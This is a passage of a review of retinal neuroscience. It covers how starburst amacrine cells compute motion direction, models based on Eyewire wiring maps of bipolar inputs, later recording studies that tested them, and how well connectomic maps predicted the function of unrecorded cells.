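If each signal has a strength of one unit and lasts 100 milliseconds, outward motion at 0.67 millimetres per second produces a peak of two units, while inward motion produces two separate peaks of one unit. At 0.2 millimetres per second the signals do not overlap in either direction, and at 5 millimetres per second they overlap in both. A single pair of contacts with such brief signals would therefore detect direction only over a limited range of speeds.

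The total input is the same for both directions of motion, but the peak differs. To turn this difference in peak into a difference in output, the dendrite needs a step that responds disproportionately to large signals, such as transmitter release that begins only above a certain voltage. Kim and colleagues suggested that transmission from starburst cells to other neurons might provide this step.

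Their full model replaces the two points with the measured distribution of contacts, and the fixed lag with a time course for each type:

*W*(*x*, *t*) = *U*ₛ(*x*)*v*ₛ(*t*) + *U*ₜ(*x*)*v*ₜ(*t*)

*O*(*t*) = [∫∫ *W*(*x*, *t* − *t*′) *I*(*x*, *t*′) d*x* d*t*′]⁺

*I*(*x*, *t*′) is the visual stimulus at position *x* along the dendrite at an earlier time *t*′. The filter *W* gives the effect of a stimulus at each position after each delay. *U*ₛ(*x*) is the amount of type 2 input at position *x*, estimated from contact area, and *v*ₛ(*t*) is the time course of the type 2 response. The subscript stands for "sustained", because type 2 keeps responding while a change in light level lasts. *U*ₜ(*x*) and *v*ₜ(*t*) are the equivalents for type 3a, whose response is "transient", or brief. The integral multiplies the stimulus by the filter at every position and delay and sums the results. The brackets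 with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. *O*(*t*) is the dendrite's output at time *t*.

A moving object traces a slanted line on a graph of position against time. The filter is slanted too, because its slow part lies near the cell body and its fast part farther out. The output is largest when the slants match, as they do for outward motion. If both bipolar types had the same time course or the same distribution along the dendrite, the model would respond equally to stripes drifting in either direction.

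The brief response of type 3a adds a second effect because, in the model, it rises and then dips below its resting level. The dip comes one lag after the type 2 response to the same stimulus. In the inward example, if the type 3a response is immediate, its dip follows 150 milliseconds later, exactly when the type 2 signal arrives, and cancels some of that signal. The model thus strengthens the response to outward motion, as in a motion detector devised by Werner Reichardt, and weakens the response to inward motion, as in Barlow and Levick's proposal. Kim and colleagues expected the combination to be more selective than either mechanism alone.

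Barlow and Levick attributed the cancellation to inhibition, but bipolar cells are thought to be excitatory. In this model, the dip means that type 3a cells release less glutamate than at rest. This could work for faint stimuli if the cells release a fair amount at rest, but release cannot fall below zero, so the cancellation may be weaker for strong stimuli.

The model's selectivity for drifting stripes peaks at a speed of λ/(2πτ), where λ is the distance between successive stripes and τ is the lag. With a lag of 75 milliseconds, about two stripes pass any given point each second at that speed, whatever their spacing.

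### The ON pathway

The 2014 study combined wiring from OFF starburst cells with earlier physiological recordings of direction selectivity in the dendrites of ON starburst cells. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016) addressed this mismatch in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off...* by reconstructing 77 ON starburst cells and 271 ON bipolar axons from the same volume.

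Greene and colleagues first used small differences in depth and thickness to split type 5 into three types, 5i, 5t and 5o. Within each type, the axons covered the retina with little overlap. Type 5i matched Helmstaedter and colleagues' 5A almost perfectly, and 5t and 5o together made up their mixed group, 5R.

Type 7 contacted ON starburst dendrites near the cell body, and types 5i and 5t contacted them at an intermediate distance. Type 5o made much less contact. The result hardly changed when Greene and colleagues randomly deleted some of the 5t and 5i cells, so gaps in the reconstruction probably did not cause it.

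In the ON pathway, bipolar cells contacted starburst dendrites closer to the starburst cell body than in the OFF pathway, and they touched the outer dendrites even less. Two faster bipolar types took the place of one. Depth also predicted contact better than in the OFF pathway. It predicted the main pattern for types 7, 5i and 5t, but not the scarcity of contact near the tips. The prediction was badly wrong for type 6, which spreads across all the depths that starburst dendrites occupy but makes little contact with them. Its axon has fewer branches at exactly the depth where most of the starburst dendrites lie.

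The evidence on timing was weaker than it was for the OFF cells. Greene and colleagues inferred that type 7 is sustained and type 5 transient mainly from a general pattern in which bipolar cells ending near the middle of the inner plexiform layer respond more briefly than those ending near its edges. They acknowledged one conflicting study.

Later imaging supported the general pattern but not its application to 5t. Hsiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed feature representations of natural stimuli across parallel retinal pathways*, recorded calcium signals from 57 ON bipolar cells and identified each by its anatomy. On average, the group of types that includes type 5 responded more transiently than the group that includes type 7. But the 5t cells gave slow, sustained responses and preferred slower flicker than the other ON types. The results include only five 5t cells. If they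 are representative, 5t contacts the starburst dendrite in the right place for the hypothesis but has the wrong timing, which leaves 5i as the better candidate for the fast input.

### Contact, timing and a prediction

The two Eyewire studies directly measured only one part of the mechanism, contact area, and all their measurements came from one piece of one retina. The stain hid the synapses, and nobody knew how to recognise a bipolar cell's output sites reliably by shape, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that more contact meant more synapses. This assumption is safer here than in a comparison between bipolar cell types, because the main finding concerns how each type's contact changes with distance along the dendrite. The pattern is correct if a constant fraction of a type's contacts are synapses, even if that fraction is unknown, but it would be wrong if the fraction varied along the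 dendrite.

Another problem is that the lag came from recordings, so it applies only if the type 2 cells in the images are the same type as the type 2 cells recorded. Kim and colleagues matched them by their density in the retina, and on that basis swapped the names that Helmstaedter and colleagues had given to types 1 and 2. If the match is wrong, they assigned the lag to the wrong cells.

Where a recording is made also matters. According to the published reviews of *Cone bipolar cell synapses generate transient versus sustained signals in parallel ON...* (2025), bipolar cell types 5, 6 and 7 responded indistinguishably at their cell bodies, but the glutamate released onto two kinds of ganglion cell differed in speed. The 2013 recordings avoided inferring a bipolar cell's output from its cell body because they measured activity in the axon terminals or the glutamate around them. But neither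 Eyewire study measured the timing of the glutamate that reaches starburst dendrites.

The model also assumes that the signals add linearly inside the dendrite before the final step, and it omits inhibition. Kim and colleagues thought inhibition might strengthen the preference.

They did not claim that the delay before the synapse was the only one. Signals must also take some time to travel along the dendrite, and both delays would favour outward motion at the tip. But they estimated from the standard theory of passive dendrites that the travel time was much shorter than the lag between types 2 and 3a. This agrees with a later simulation in *Realistic retinal modeling unravels the differential role of excitation and inhibition...* (2021), where voltages at the cell body and in the outer dendrites of a passive starburst cell were only a few milliseconds apart.

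Kim and colleagues proposed testing which delay matters more by recording the voltage at the cell body while stimulating small spots at different distances along a dendrite. If the main delay arises in the dendrite, responses to more distant spots should arrive later. If it arises in the bipolar cells, those responses should arrive sooner, even though the signals have farther to travel, because the faster bipolar cells connect farther out. With the lag used in the example, the response to a distant spot would arrive up to 75 milliseconds before the response to a spot near the cell body.

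## How recordings tested the inferred mechanism

Two groups soon ran experiments similar to the one the 2014 Eyewire study had proposed. They held the voltage at a starburst cell's body constant and measured the excitatory current from inputs at different distances along the dendrites. Stincic and colleagues (2016) recorded from ON cells and found no clear change in the current's time course with distance. Fransen and Borghuis (2017) found substantial differences, mainly in OFF cells.

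These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2014 study made its case for OFF cells, and the evidence on timing was always weaker for ON cells. Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* that an electrode at the cell body controls the voltage poorly in such long, thin dendrites. The dendrite also smooths currents from distant synapses, so a brief input far out can look like a slow one. That error would tend to hide the predicted difference, so the negative result is the weaker evidence.

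### Where excitation reaches the dendrite

The position of the inputs could favour outward motion even if all bipolar cells had the same timing. In *A Role for Synaptic Input Distribution in a Dendritic Computation of Motion* (2016), Vlasits, Morrie, Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues located the excitatory inputs to mouse starburst cells by mapping where light excited the cell, releasing glutamate at chosen points on the dendrites, and labelling a protein that marks excitatory synapses. Most of the inputs lay towards the cell body, away from the sites near the dendrite tips where the cell releases transmitter.

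An object moving outwards therefore excites the inputs one after another in the direction their signals travel, towards the release sites, so the signals can add up on the way. When the object moves inwards, the signals arrive more spread out in time. Vlasits and colleagues compared simulations with calcium signals recorded near the release sites and concluded that this arrangement of inputs supports computing direction within the dendrite.

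On its own, the arrangement may not achieve much. Gaynes and colleagues simulated a mouse starburst cell with 200 bipolar inputs, all within 110 micrometres of the cell body, and measured its selectivity as:

selectivity = (outward response − inward response) ÷ (outward response + inward response)

The researchers gave the model glutamate signals based on recordings from retinas. When all the bipolar cells responded identically, selectivity was only 5% for ON cells and 7% for OFF cells, meaning the outward response was 11% to 15% larger than the inward one. Even these figures are on the high side, because the simulation was allowed to adjust the membrane's properties to get the best result. The researchers also cite experiments in which starburst cells with abnormal shapes kept nearly normal selectivity, so selectivity does not seem to depend heavily on the cell's exact shape.

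Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, reconstructed starburst cells from another mouse retina, this time with a stain that showed the synapses. They too found inputs on the inner part of the dendrite and outputs on the outer part. In ON cells, type 7 bipolar cells connected mainly near the cell body and type 5 cells farther out, as Greene and colleagues had inferred from contact area. The Eyewire studies had assumed that more contact meant more synapses, and the new map removed much of the doubt about this.

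### Inhibition between starburst cells

Starburst cells also inhibit each other, which offers another explanation for their preference. When a cell's right-pointing dendrite overlaps the left-pointing dendrite of its neighbour to the right, an object moving right excites the right-pointing dendrite first. That dendrite then inhibits the left-pointing one, which can do little to inhibit it in return. Hanson and colleagues describe this mutual inhibition and the ordered wiring of bipolar cells as two mechanisms that depend on the network.

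A wiring diagram can show where the inhibition arrives, and Ding and colleagues found that this differs between species. In the mouse, starburst cells inhibit each other mostly near the cell body, but in the rabbit, the inhibitory inputs are distributed very differently. The rabbit data came from an older reconstruction of about half the dendrites of one OFF cell, so they give little idea of how much rabbits vary.

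Ding and colleagues then built a model network to explore the effect of this difference. It suggested that the mouse's wiring tunes starburst cells to slower movement across the retina. A mouse has a smaller eye than a rabbit, so an object moving at the same angular speed covers less distance on the mouse's retina each second. The wiring would compensate for this and keep both animals sensitive to similar angular speeds. Calcium imaging of mouse starburst dendrites agreed with the model's predictions. This is a good example of wiring predicting a response, although the prediction and its test appeared in the same paper and the model needed assumptions about the cells' electrical properties.

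Experiments that remove inhibition show that it contributes to the preference in some conditions but is not the sole cause. *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity* (2016) describes mice in which starburst cells either could not release GABA or lacked receptors for it. Preventing release removes only the inhibition from starburst cells, while removing the receptors also blocks GABA from other amacrine cells. The comparison showed that the OFF pathway needs inhibition from these other cells to reach its best selectivity. A model that included only the synapses between starburst cells would omit this inhibition.

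Hanson and colleagues found that removing a GABA receptor from starburst cells had little effect on the tuning of the cells' output unless the researchers also blocked the bipolar input and drove the cells directly. This suggests that bipolar input and inhibition between starburst cells can each partly compensate for the loss of the other.

### Glutamate release along the dendrite

In *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022) measured the timing of bipolar input at the dendrites of mouse ON starburst cells, which none of these other experiments did. They made the cells produce a fluorescent glutamate sensor, so each stretch of dendrite brightened when bipolar cells released glutamate onto it. In some retinas, so few cells carried the sensor that the researchers could follow individual dendrites,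 20 in all.

Researchers showed the retina a spot of light 200 micrometres wide for two seconds. The glutamate signal peaked at about the same height all along the dendrite, then fell to a plateau that was almost three times as high near the cell body as farther out. The ratio of plateau to peak, which is 0 for a purely brief response and 1 for a fully sustained one, fell from 0.33 near the cell body to 0.16 farther out. In retinas where many starburst cells carried the sensor, it fell from 0.34 to 0.21.

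This is the most direct support for space-time wiring so far, but the difference is not quite the lag that the 2014 model assumed. In these ON cells, the inner and outer inputs began at similar times and rose at similar speeds, but the inner inputs lasted longer.

The hypothesis can hold even without a delay. In another set of simulations, Gaynes and colleagues used an algorithm to design the bipolar responses that would make a starburst cell most selective. When the algorithm could vary the responses freely, selectivity reached 37%. It reached 35% when the inner and outer inputs could differ only in how fast their responses decayed, and 29% when they could differ only in delay.

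A simple calculation shows how a difference in duration can signal direction. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that release at a single site peaks at 5 to 10 vesicles per second, then settles to about 3 per second near the cell body and 1 per second farther out. If an inner and an outer site both peak at 8 vesicles per second, a wide bar moving slowly outwards produces a highest total of 11, because the inner site has settled to 3 by the time the outer one peaks. The same bar moving inwards produces a highest total of 9, because the outer site has settled to 1 by the time the inner one peaks.

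| Stimulus | Highest total, outward motion | Highest total, inward motion |
|---|---|---|
| Wide bar, slow | 3 + 8 = 11 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Wide bar, fast | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Narrow bar, slow | 8 | 8 |

A fast bar reaches the second site before the response at the first has settled, and a narrow bar leaves the first site before it reaches the second. The difference in duration therefore helps only with fairly large, slow objects.

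Srivastava and colleagues reached the same conclusion about speed with a more realistic model. They simulated a single dendrite with six inner and 12 outer inputs, placed according to Ding and colleagues' map, and moved a bar 400 micrometres wide along it. The dendrite preferred outward motion most clearly below 0.5 millimetres per second. Swapping the sustained and brief inputs reversed the preference, and making all the inputs alike greatly weakened it. The reversed preference was weaker than the original, which suggests that the dendrite's own properties also favour outward motion. Real starburst dendrites are selective from 0.1 to 2 millimetres per second, so other mechanisms must contribute at the higher speeds.

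The difference in duration also depended on the stimulus and was clearest for spots more than 200 micrometres wide. This may explain why earlier surveys, which used spots just large enough to cover one bipolar cell's receptive field, had found little difference between bipolar types. When the researchers used rapid random flicker instead of a steady spot, the inner and outer inputs did not differ significantly. Both inputs rose and then dipped, whereas the 2014 model required a dip only in the outer input.

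The difference between inner and outer inputs persisted when drugs blocked inhibition, so Srivastava and colleagues suspect that it comes partly from excitation spreading through gap junctions between bipolar cells, or between bipolar and amacrine cells. If they are right, the timing that the hypothesis relies on depends partly on gap junctions, which are among the hardest connections to see in electron micrographs.

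The source of the brief signals is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers confirmed sustained glutamate release from type 7 terminals, but they could not get the sensor into type 5 cells. Type 5i is a more likely source than type 5t, which gave slow responses in Hsiang and colleagues' few recordings. The voltage in type 5i cells stays raised while a light is on, but *Cone bipolar cell synapses generate transient versus sustained signals* suggests that their output can still be brief, because much of the change from sustained to brief signals seems to happen when bipolar cells release glutamate. The measurements come from ganglion cells, so it remains uncertain whether the same bipolar cells send brief signals to starburst dendrites.

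### What changes when the object moves

A flashed spot covers a bipolar cell's whole receptive field at once, but a moving object crosses it gradually. Light in the surround, the outer part of the receptive field, opposes the effect of light in the centre. If the surround acts with a delay, an object that starts in the centre and moves out will excite the cell before the opposing signal arrives. An object that enters from outside will trigger the opposing signal first and produce a weaker response.

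*Center-surround interactions underlie bipolar cell motion sensitivity in the mouse retina* describes a test with a small bar that travelled 100 micrometres. Many bipolar terminals released more glutamate when the bar started in the centre of their receptive field than when it stopped there. When the bar crossed the whole receptive field, its direction did not affect release. The preference for bars that started in the centre was stronger in groups of bipolar cells with stronger surrounds (a correlation of 0.72 across 13 groups). The researchers also found this preference in the glutamate that reached ON starburst dendrites.

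This gives the starburst cell another source of directional information. Bipolar cells near the starburst cell's body respond strongly when an object starts moving there, but more weakly when it starts near a dendrite's tip and moves inwards. In simulated ON and OFF dendrites with no inhibitory synapses, the bipolar cells' surrounds were the main source of the preference for outward motion.

However, the simulated advantage depended on where the motion began. When the bar started 150 micrometres further back, on the far side of the starburst cell, it passed through the receptive fields of the inner bipolar cells instead of starting in them. The simulated ON dendrite then preferred inward motion at high speeds. Real dendrites do not, so surrounds cannot be the whole explanation. Calcium imaging did show that many starburst dendrites respond best to motion over distances of only about 70 to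 100 micrometres, as expected from the model.

The result also weakens the argument against a passive delay in the dendrite. That argument rested on the cell body responding more strongly to expanding rings than to contracting ones. But an expanding ring starts near the cell body, where the inner bipolar cells would respond strongly to it. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* and therefore avoid such stimuli. Some of the preference recorded at the cell body may come from the bipolar cells. If so, a passive delay in the dendrite is a more plausible contributor than the 2014 study allowed.

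Other work suggests that some bipolar terminals prefer one direction even when an object passes all the way through their receptive field. Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) found such terminals on type 2 and type 7 bipolar cells and traced the effect partly to amacrine cells with wide branches. These are the types that contact starburst dendrites near the cell body, type 2 in the OFF pathway and type 7 in the ON pathway. The terminals would strengthen the starburst cell's preference if they contacted dendrites pointing in the direction the terminals prefer, but Gaynes and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody knew whether they did.

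Gaynes and colleagues used bars that passed over the whole starburst cell, at five speeds, to avoid the effects of where motion starts. They imaged glutamate at 334 small regions on mouse ON starburst cells and 135 on OFF cells, and sorted the responses into seven ON and six OFF groups.

They also compared the time each group took to respond to a flash with the time it took to respond to a moving bar. The order was almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of −0.98. The groups that responded latest to a flash responded earliest to the bar because they had wider receptive fields, so the bar reached the edge of the field sooner. Roughly:

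start of response, relative to the bar's arrival at the centre = lag after a flash − (receptive-field radius ÷ speed)

Suppose one bipolar cell has a lag of 150 milliseconds and a receptive-field radius of 100 micrometres, while another has a lag of 75 milliseconds and a radius of 25 micrometres. A bar moving at 0.5 millimetres per second takes 200 milliseconds to cross the larger radius and 50 to cross the smaller one. The cell that responds more slowly to a flash therefore responds earlier to the bar, starting 50 milliseconds before the bar reaches its centre, while the other cell starts 25 milliseconds after the bar reaches its own.

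This is a serious problem for the original model, which treated a lag measured with other stimuli as a fixed property of each bipolar type. The size of the problem is less certain, because most groups had receptive fields only 50 to 100 micrometres wide, and the very strong correlation probably depends a lot on a few groups with much wider ones.

Gaynes and colleagues then used the responses to moving bars to search for the best arrangement of inputs along a simulated starburst dendrite. The best one had sustained inputs near the cell body and brief ones farther out, as in the space-time hypothesis. Selectivity reached 17% in ON cells and 21% in OFF cells, so the outward response was about 1.4 to 1.5 times the inward one. This was roughly three times the selectivity with identical inputs, but only about half that with the invented responses, because the real signals were too slow. The best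 brief ON signal took about 300 milliseconds to rise, compared with 45 for the ideal one.

Gaynes and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit because their algorithm could place each kind of input wherever it helped most, without having to match the real wiring. They concluded that starburst cells must also use other mechanisms. Srivastava and colleagues knew where on the dendrite each signal arrived, but they used stationary spots rather than the moving bars that Gaynes and colleagues used.

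### A starburst cell in the macaque

In *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022), Kim, Peterson and colleagues recorded from starburst cells in macaque monkeys and reconstructed some of their inputs. Macaque starburst dendrites also prefer outward motion. They receive sustained signals from midget bipolar cells along their whole length and brief signals from DB4/5 bipolar cells only in their outer parts. This arrangement resembles the one in the mouse, but the bipolar cell types differ, and in the mouse the excitatory inputs stop about two-thirds of the way to the dendrite tips.

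Wu and colleagues used this anatomy to compare bipolar timing with delay along the dendrite. They simulated an ON starburst cell and moved bars 50 to 500 micrometres wide across it, at speeds from 0.1 to 10 millimetres per second. They then replaced the DB4/5 cells with midget cells, so all the inputs had the same timing and any remaining directional preference had to come from the dendrite.

Bipolar timing contributed most for large, slow objects, and most of all when the bar was about as wide as the dendrite was long, whereas delay in the dendrite contributed most for small, fast objects. The delay worked best at about 2 millimetres per second, when the object kept pace with the signals travelling along the dendrite.

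At that speed, a signal takes 50 milliseconds to travel 100 micrometres, which is close to the bipolar lag in the 2014 model. The 2014 study and the 2021 simulation of a passive starburst cell had both produced much shorter delays. Until someone measures the delay directly, estimates of this mechanism's importance will depend on the model used.

Voltage-gated calcium channels could then amplify a small preference from either source. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the peak voltage for inward motion was 72% of that for outward motion without the channels and 54% with them. The corresponding figure for calcium, which triggers transmitter release, was 22%. Most of the final selectivity in this example thus came from a threshold in the dendrite. But in other versions of the model, signals for both directions crossed the threshold, or neither did, and the channels added no selectivity.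 The model had no way to keep signals near the threshold, and Wu and colleagues think the real circuit needs one.

The mouse version of the model gave similar results, even though it had about 340 bipolar inputs and the macaque version had fewer than 100. The exact number of inputs and the gap near the tips therefore seem less important than the properties of the dendrite and the relative positions of the sustained and brief inputs. However, both versions used only plausible approximations of the bipolar responses, and neither included inhibition between starburst cells.

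The same speed on the retina also corresponds to different speeds in the visual scene for the two animals. One degree of the visual scene covers about 200 micrometres of a macaque's retina but only about 30 of a mouse's. The limit of 0.5 millimetres per second that Srivastava and colleagues found for bipolar timing corresponds to about 16 degrees per second for a mouse and 2.5 for a macaque. If the same limit applied to macaques, bipolar timing would help them only with very slow motion. Gaynes and colleagues suggest that primate bipolar cells may respond faster, which would raise the limit, but they had no recordings of those cells' responses to motion.

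### One mechanism or several

The evidence favours several mechanisms that add up, with their shares depending on the stimulus.

| Mechanism | What the wiring shows | What recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar timing | Different bipolar types contact the inner and outer dendrite in the mouse. The macaque has a similar order. | In mouse ON cells, inner inputs last longer but do not lag. The difference disappears with rapid flicker. |
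| Delay and voltage-gated channels in the dendrite | The dendrites are thin and, in the mouse, their inputs lie away from the release sites. The channels are invisible. | The preference survives when drugs block inhibition. Mouse cells with abnormal shapes remain nearly as selective as normal ones. |
| Inhibition onto starburst cells | Starburst cells inhibit each other, mostly near the cell body in the mouse. The pattern differs in the rabbit. | Removing a GABA receptor from mouse starburst cells has little effect on the tuning of their output. The OFF pathway works best with inhibition from other amacrine cells. |
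| Bipolar surrounds | The map shows which bipolar types make contact, but not the strength or delay of their surrounds. | Bipolar cells release more glutamate onto ON starburst dendrites when motion starts nearby, but not when an object passes through. |

A mechanism may be important even if selectivity survives its loss, because other mechanisms may compensate or the experimenters may have chosen a stimulus for which it does little. An experimenter who tested only small, fast objects could conclude that bipolar timing hardly matters, while one who tested only large, slow objects could conclude the same about delay in the dendrite. Much of the disagreement since 2014 may have arisen this way, although differences between species and between the ON and OFF pathways also contribute.

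Starburst cells have the anatomy that every mechanism in the table requires, so wiring alone could not have distinguished between the mechanisms. To choose between them, researchers had to measure or assume how long glutamate release lasts, how fast signals travel along the dendrite and how strong the surrounds are.

The reconstructions were still valuable because they led to a testable prediction, that excitation should be more sustained near the cell body than farther out. Srivastava and colleagues found this in ON cells in 2022, but the original proposal concerned OFF cells. A full test would require imaging glutamate at known positions along OFF dendrites while a large object passes over the whole cell, which none of these studies did.

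## Predictions about unrecorded cells and what became of them

The space-time hypothesis made a prediction about starburst cells, which physiologists had already recorded from for years. Predicting the response of a cell that nobody has recorded is a harder test of a wiring diagram. Helmstaedter and colleagues attempted this in 2013 with their map of e2006, a retina from which no recordings had been made. They made four proposals about function, based on the proportion of a cell's contact area shared with each type of neighbour.

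| Cell | Proposal | Contact area behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gc31-56 (ganglion cell) | It responds to motion, perhaps to its direction | 7.1% with OFF starburst cells, 5.4% with ON starburst cells | Untested, as far as is known |
| ac44-54 (amacrine cell) | It inhibits W3 ganglion cells when a bright spot appears, so they respond more to dark spots | 7.0% and 6.2% with the two W3 types, 7.9% with type 5R bipolar cells | Not tested directly, and recordings suggest another explanation |
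| ac43-49 (amacrine cell) | It suppresses W3 cells when something moves close by | 6.8% of the contact area of one W3 type | Probably wrong about inhibition, if a later match is correct |
| XBC (bipolar cell) | It helps the retina adapt to brightness | 15.5% and 7.1% with two amacrine types | Type confirmed, function untested as far as is known |

Only the first proposal predicts an unknown response. The two about W3 cells offer mechanisms for responses that physiologists had already recorded, and Helmstaedter and colleagues presented the last one as speculation.

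### A ganglion cell that might detect motion

The dendrites of gc31-56 fill the space between the two sheets of starburst dendrites. Starburst cells account for 12.5% of the cell's contact area, compared with 20.6% for the ON-OFF direction-selective ganglion cells. In their summary, Helmstaedter and colleagues predicted that the cell is sensitive to motion. In the discussion, they were more cautious and asked only whether it might be direction-selective or at least sensitive to motion.

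Total contact with starburst cells is not enough to settle that question, because direction selectivity depends on which way the contacting dendrites point. The dendrites' direction is hard to check in e2006, which is too small to contain whole starburst cells.

The bipolar contacts suggest, more specifically, that gc31-56 should respond more strongly to brightening than to dimming, if contact area reflects input. Type 5 bipolar cells, which are ON cells, account for 10.7% of its contact area, while the five OFF types together account for only 5.1%. Helmstaedter and colleagues noted this imbalance as a puzzle. An anatomist who saw only the cell's shape under a light microscope would expect similar responses to brightening and dimming, because its dendrites lie symmetrically in the ON and OFF halves of the inner plexiform layer. The evidence comes from only three cells, all cut off by the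 edges of the block.

### The amacrine cells around W3

W3 cells are the most numerous ganglion cells in the mouse. They respond when a small object moves, but motion in the surrounding area silences them. They also respond much more strongly to a small dark spot than to a small bright one.

Helmstaedter and colleagues found two anatomical types that could be W3 cells. In gc44-52, or W3b, ON bipolar cells make up twice as much of the contact area as OFF bipolar cells (15.2% and 7.6%), which doesn't fit well with a cell that prefers dark spots. In gc36-51, or W3a, the shares are equal at 10.9% each, so they thought W3a was more likely to be the type that physiologists had recorded.

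Equal excitation would still not explain the preference for dark spots, so they proposed that inhibition from the amacrine cell ac44-54 does. This cell mainly contacts ON bipolar cells, so a bright spot should activate it and make it inhibit the W3 cell. They saw no equivalent pathway on the OFF side, so a dark spot would not trigger the same inhibition.

W3a has more contact with ac43-49 than with any other amacrine type. Because ac43-49 touches both ON and OFF bipolar cells, it could inhibit W3 cells when either a bright or a dark object moves nearby. Physiologists already suspected that a different amacrine cell, which has several long axons, suppresses W3 cells during motion in the surround. Helmstaedter and colleagues suggested that ac43-49 adds to this suppression near the centre of the receptive field.

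Two years later, Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015), in *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion and provides feature-selective input*, described a cell that resembles ac43-49. They recorded from amacrine cells that make VGluT3, a protein that loads glutamate into vesicles. Each cell's dendrites lie in the middle of the inner plexiform layer and cover the same area as a circle about 100 micrometres wide. The cells receive ON and OFF input, and their terminals lie against many of the excitatory synapses on W3 cells.

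The match between ac43-49 and VGluT3 cells is only an inference, and some details fit poorly. VGluT3 dendrites spread over a broad band, while the middle half of ac43-49's dendrites lies within 6% of the layer's depth. VGluT3 cells also respond more strongly to dimming than to brightening, but ac43-49 has more contact with the ON bipolar cells of group 5R (9.3%) than with OFF type 4 (5.0%).

If the match is right, the 2013 proposal was wrong about the sign of the connection, because VGluT3 cells excite W3 cells. In mutant mice without VGluT3, W3 cells received less excitation and responded less to moving objects.

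The proposal based on the map may have been right that the VGluT3 cell connects to the W3 cell and contributes to its surround suppression, but wrong about the mechanism. The VGluT3 cell depolarised when researchers moved stripes only in the centre of its receptive field, but hyperpolarised (became less active) when they moved the stripes in the centre and surround together. Motion in the surround therefore removes some of the W3 cell's excitation.

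The W3 cells' preference for dark spots may already be present in their excitatory input. In the recordings, VGluT3 cells respond more strongly to dimming, and the excitatory input to W3 cells has similar tuning. Inhibition from ac44-54 could still contribute. Testing this would require silencing ac44-54 and checking whether W3 cells responded more to bright spots.

Helmstaedter and colleagues had good reason to expect inhibition, because most amacrine cells are inhibitory. Even identifying the cell as a VGluT3 cell would not have settled whether it excited or inhibited its target. In *Target-specific glycinergic transmission from VGluT3-expressing amacrine cells shapes suppressive contrast responses*, Tien, Kim and Kerschensteiner (2016) activated VGluT3 cells with light and found that they inhibit another type of ganglion cell with glycine. The effect thus depends on the receiving cell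 as well as the sending one. According to the review *Presynaptic Proteins and Their Roles in Visual Processing by the Retina*, it is still unclear how the cell regulates the release of its two transmitters.

Wiring was more useful for these cells when recordings came first. *A circuit suppressing retinal drive to the optokinetic system* looked for the cells that use glycine to suppress ON direction-selective ganglion cells during fast motion by tracing the neurons that make non-ribbon synapses on one such ganglion cell. Starburst cells, which do not release glycine, made 83% of the amacrine synapses. VGluT3 cells made only 9%, or 40 synapses from 16 cells, but they were almost the only plausible source of glycine. The map narrowed the search, but ranking the inputs by synapse count alone would have wrongly favored starburst cells. Identifying VGluT3 cells also required earlier work on which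 transmitters each cell type releases.

A list of the VGluT3 cell's partners would also miss differences within the cell. Its inputs and outputs are mixed together on the same dendrites, so *Subcellular pathways through VGluT3-expressing mouse amacrine cells provide locally tuned object-motion-selective signals* (Friedrichsen, Hsiang and colleagues, 2024) combined a reconstruction with calcium imaging inside the dendrites to find out how signals travel between the synapses.

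### The XBC

The XBC's outputs are unusual because it has little contact with ganglion cells and mainly touches two types of amacrine cell. One of them, ac38-56, has dendrites in both the ON and OFF halves of the inner plexiform layer and accounts for 10.0% of the contact area of an OFF ganglion cell. The proposal is that the XBC, which ends in the ON half, could influence OFF ganglion cells through ac38-56.

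Because XBCs are sparse, Helmstaedter and colleagues expected them to carry little spatial detail. The cells' small dendrites also seemed unlikely to collect signals from every cone of any one type. Such a coarse signal might be enough to adjust the retina to overall brightness.

In Eyewire II, Ströh and colleagues found that the XBC has larger synaptic ribbons than most cone bipolar types. This supports classifying it as a separate type but does not support its proposed function, since they recorded only from cells in the ganglion cell layer. The proposal is also too vague to test decisively, because it does not specify how the XBC responds to light or what should happen to vision without it.

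### How far cell type predicts response

Researchers can also use a map less directly, by identifying a cell's type from its anatomy and assuming it responds like other cells of that type. In *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology*, Bae, Mu and colleagues (2018) examined how well anatomy and response agree in e2198. They obtained calcium signals for 326 of the 396 ganglion cells that Eyewire players had helped reconstruct. An earlier survey had recorded more than 11,000 cells from 50 retinas, but fewer than 1% of those cells had reconstructed dendrites.

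Bae and colleagues used only anatomy to classify the cells, so they could compare the resulting groups with the responses fairly. They began by looking for the depths that best divide the inner plexiform layer. For each possible boundary, they measured how much of every cell's arbor lay on either side and calculated:

segregation = distance between the two clusters of cells ÷ average width of a cluster

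For bipolar cells, the best boundary lay at 47% of the layer's depth, which matches the border between ON and OFF cells. Researchers could therefore find a functional boundary from anatomy alone, but they needed recordings to tell which side was ON.

The researchers first divided ganglion cells into central cells, whose dendrites lie mostly between the starburst sheets, and marginal cells, whose dendrites lie mostly outside them. They then divided these into six large groups and finally into 47 clusters. To check whether a cluster was a single type, they tested whether the combined density of its dendrites was roughly the same across the retina. They preferred this to the usual test for tiling because the dendrites of some mouse ganglion cell types overlap heavily. Twenty-four clusters passed, including six that matched no type they could find in the literature.

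The only stimulus was a bright bar, 1 millimetre long, moving lengthwise at 1 millimetre per second, so it covered any one point for about a second. A sustained cell keeps responding during that second, while a transient one responds mainly as the ends of the bar pass. Earlier work had suggested that marginal ganglion cells are more sustained than central ones. Bae and colleagues found a significant difference only for the inner marginal group, nearest the ganglion cell bodies. Dendrite depth is therefore a limited guide to the timing of a cell's response, and even the inner marginal result describes a group average, not individual cells.

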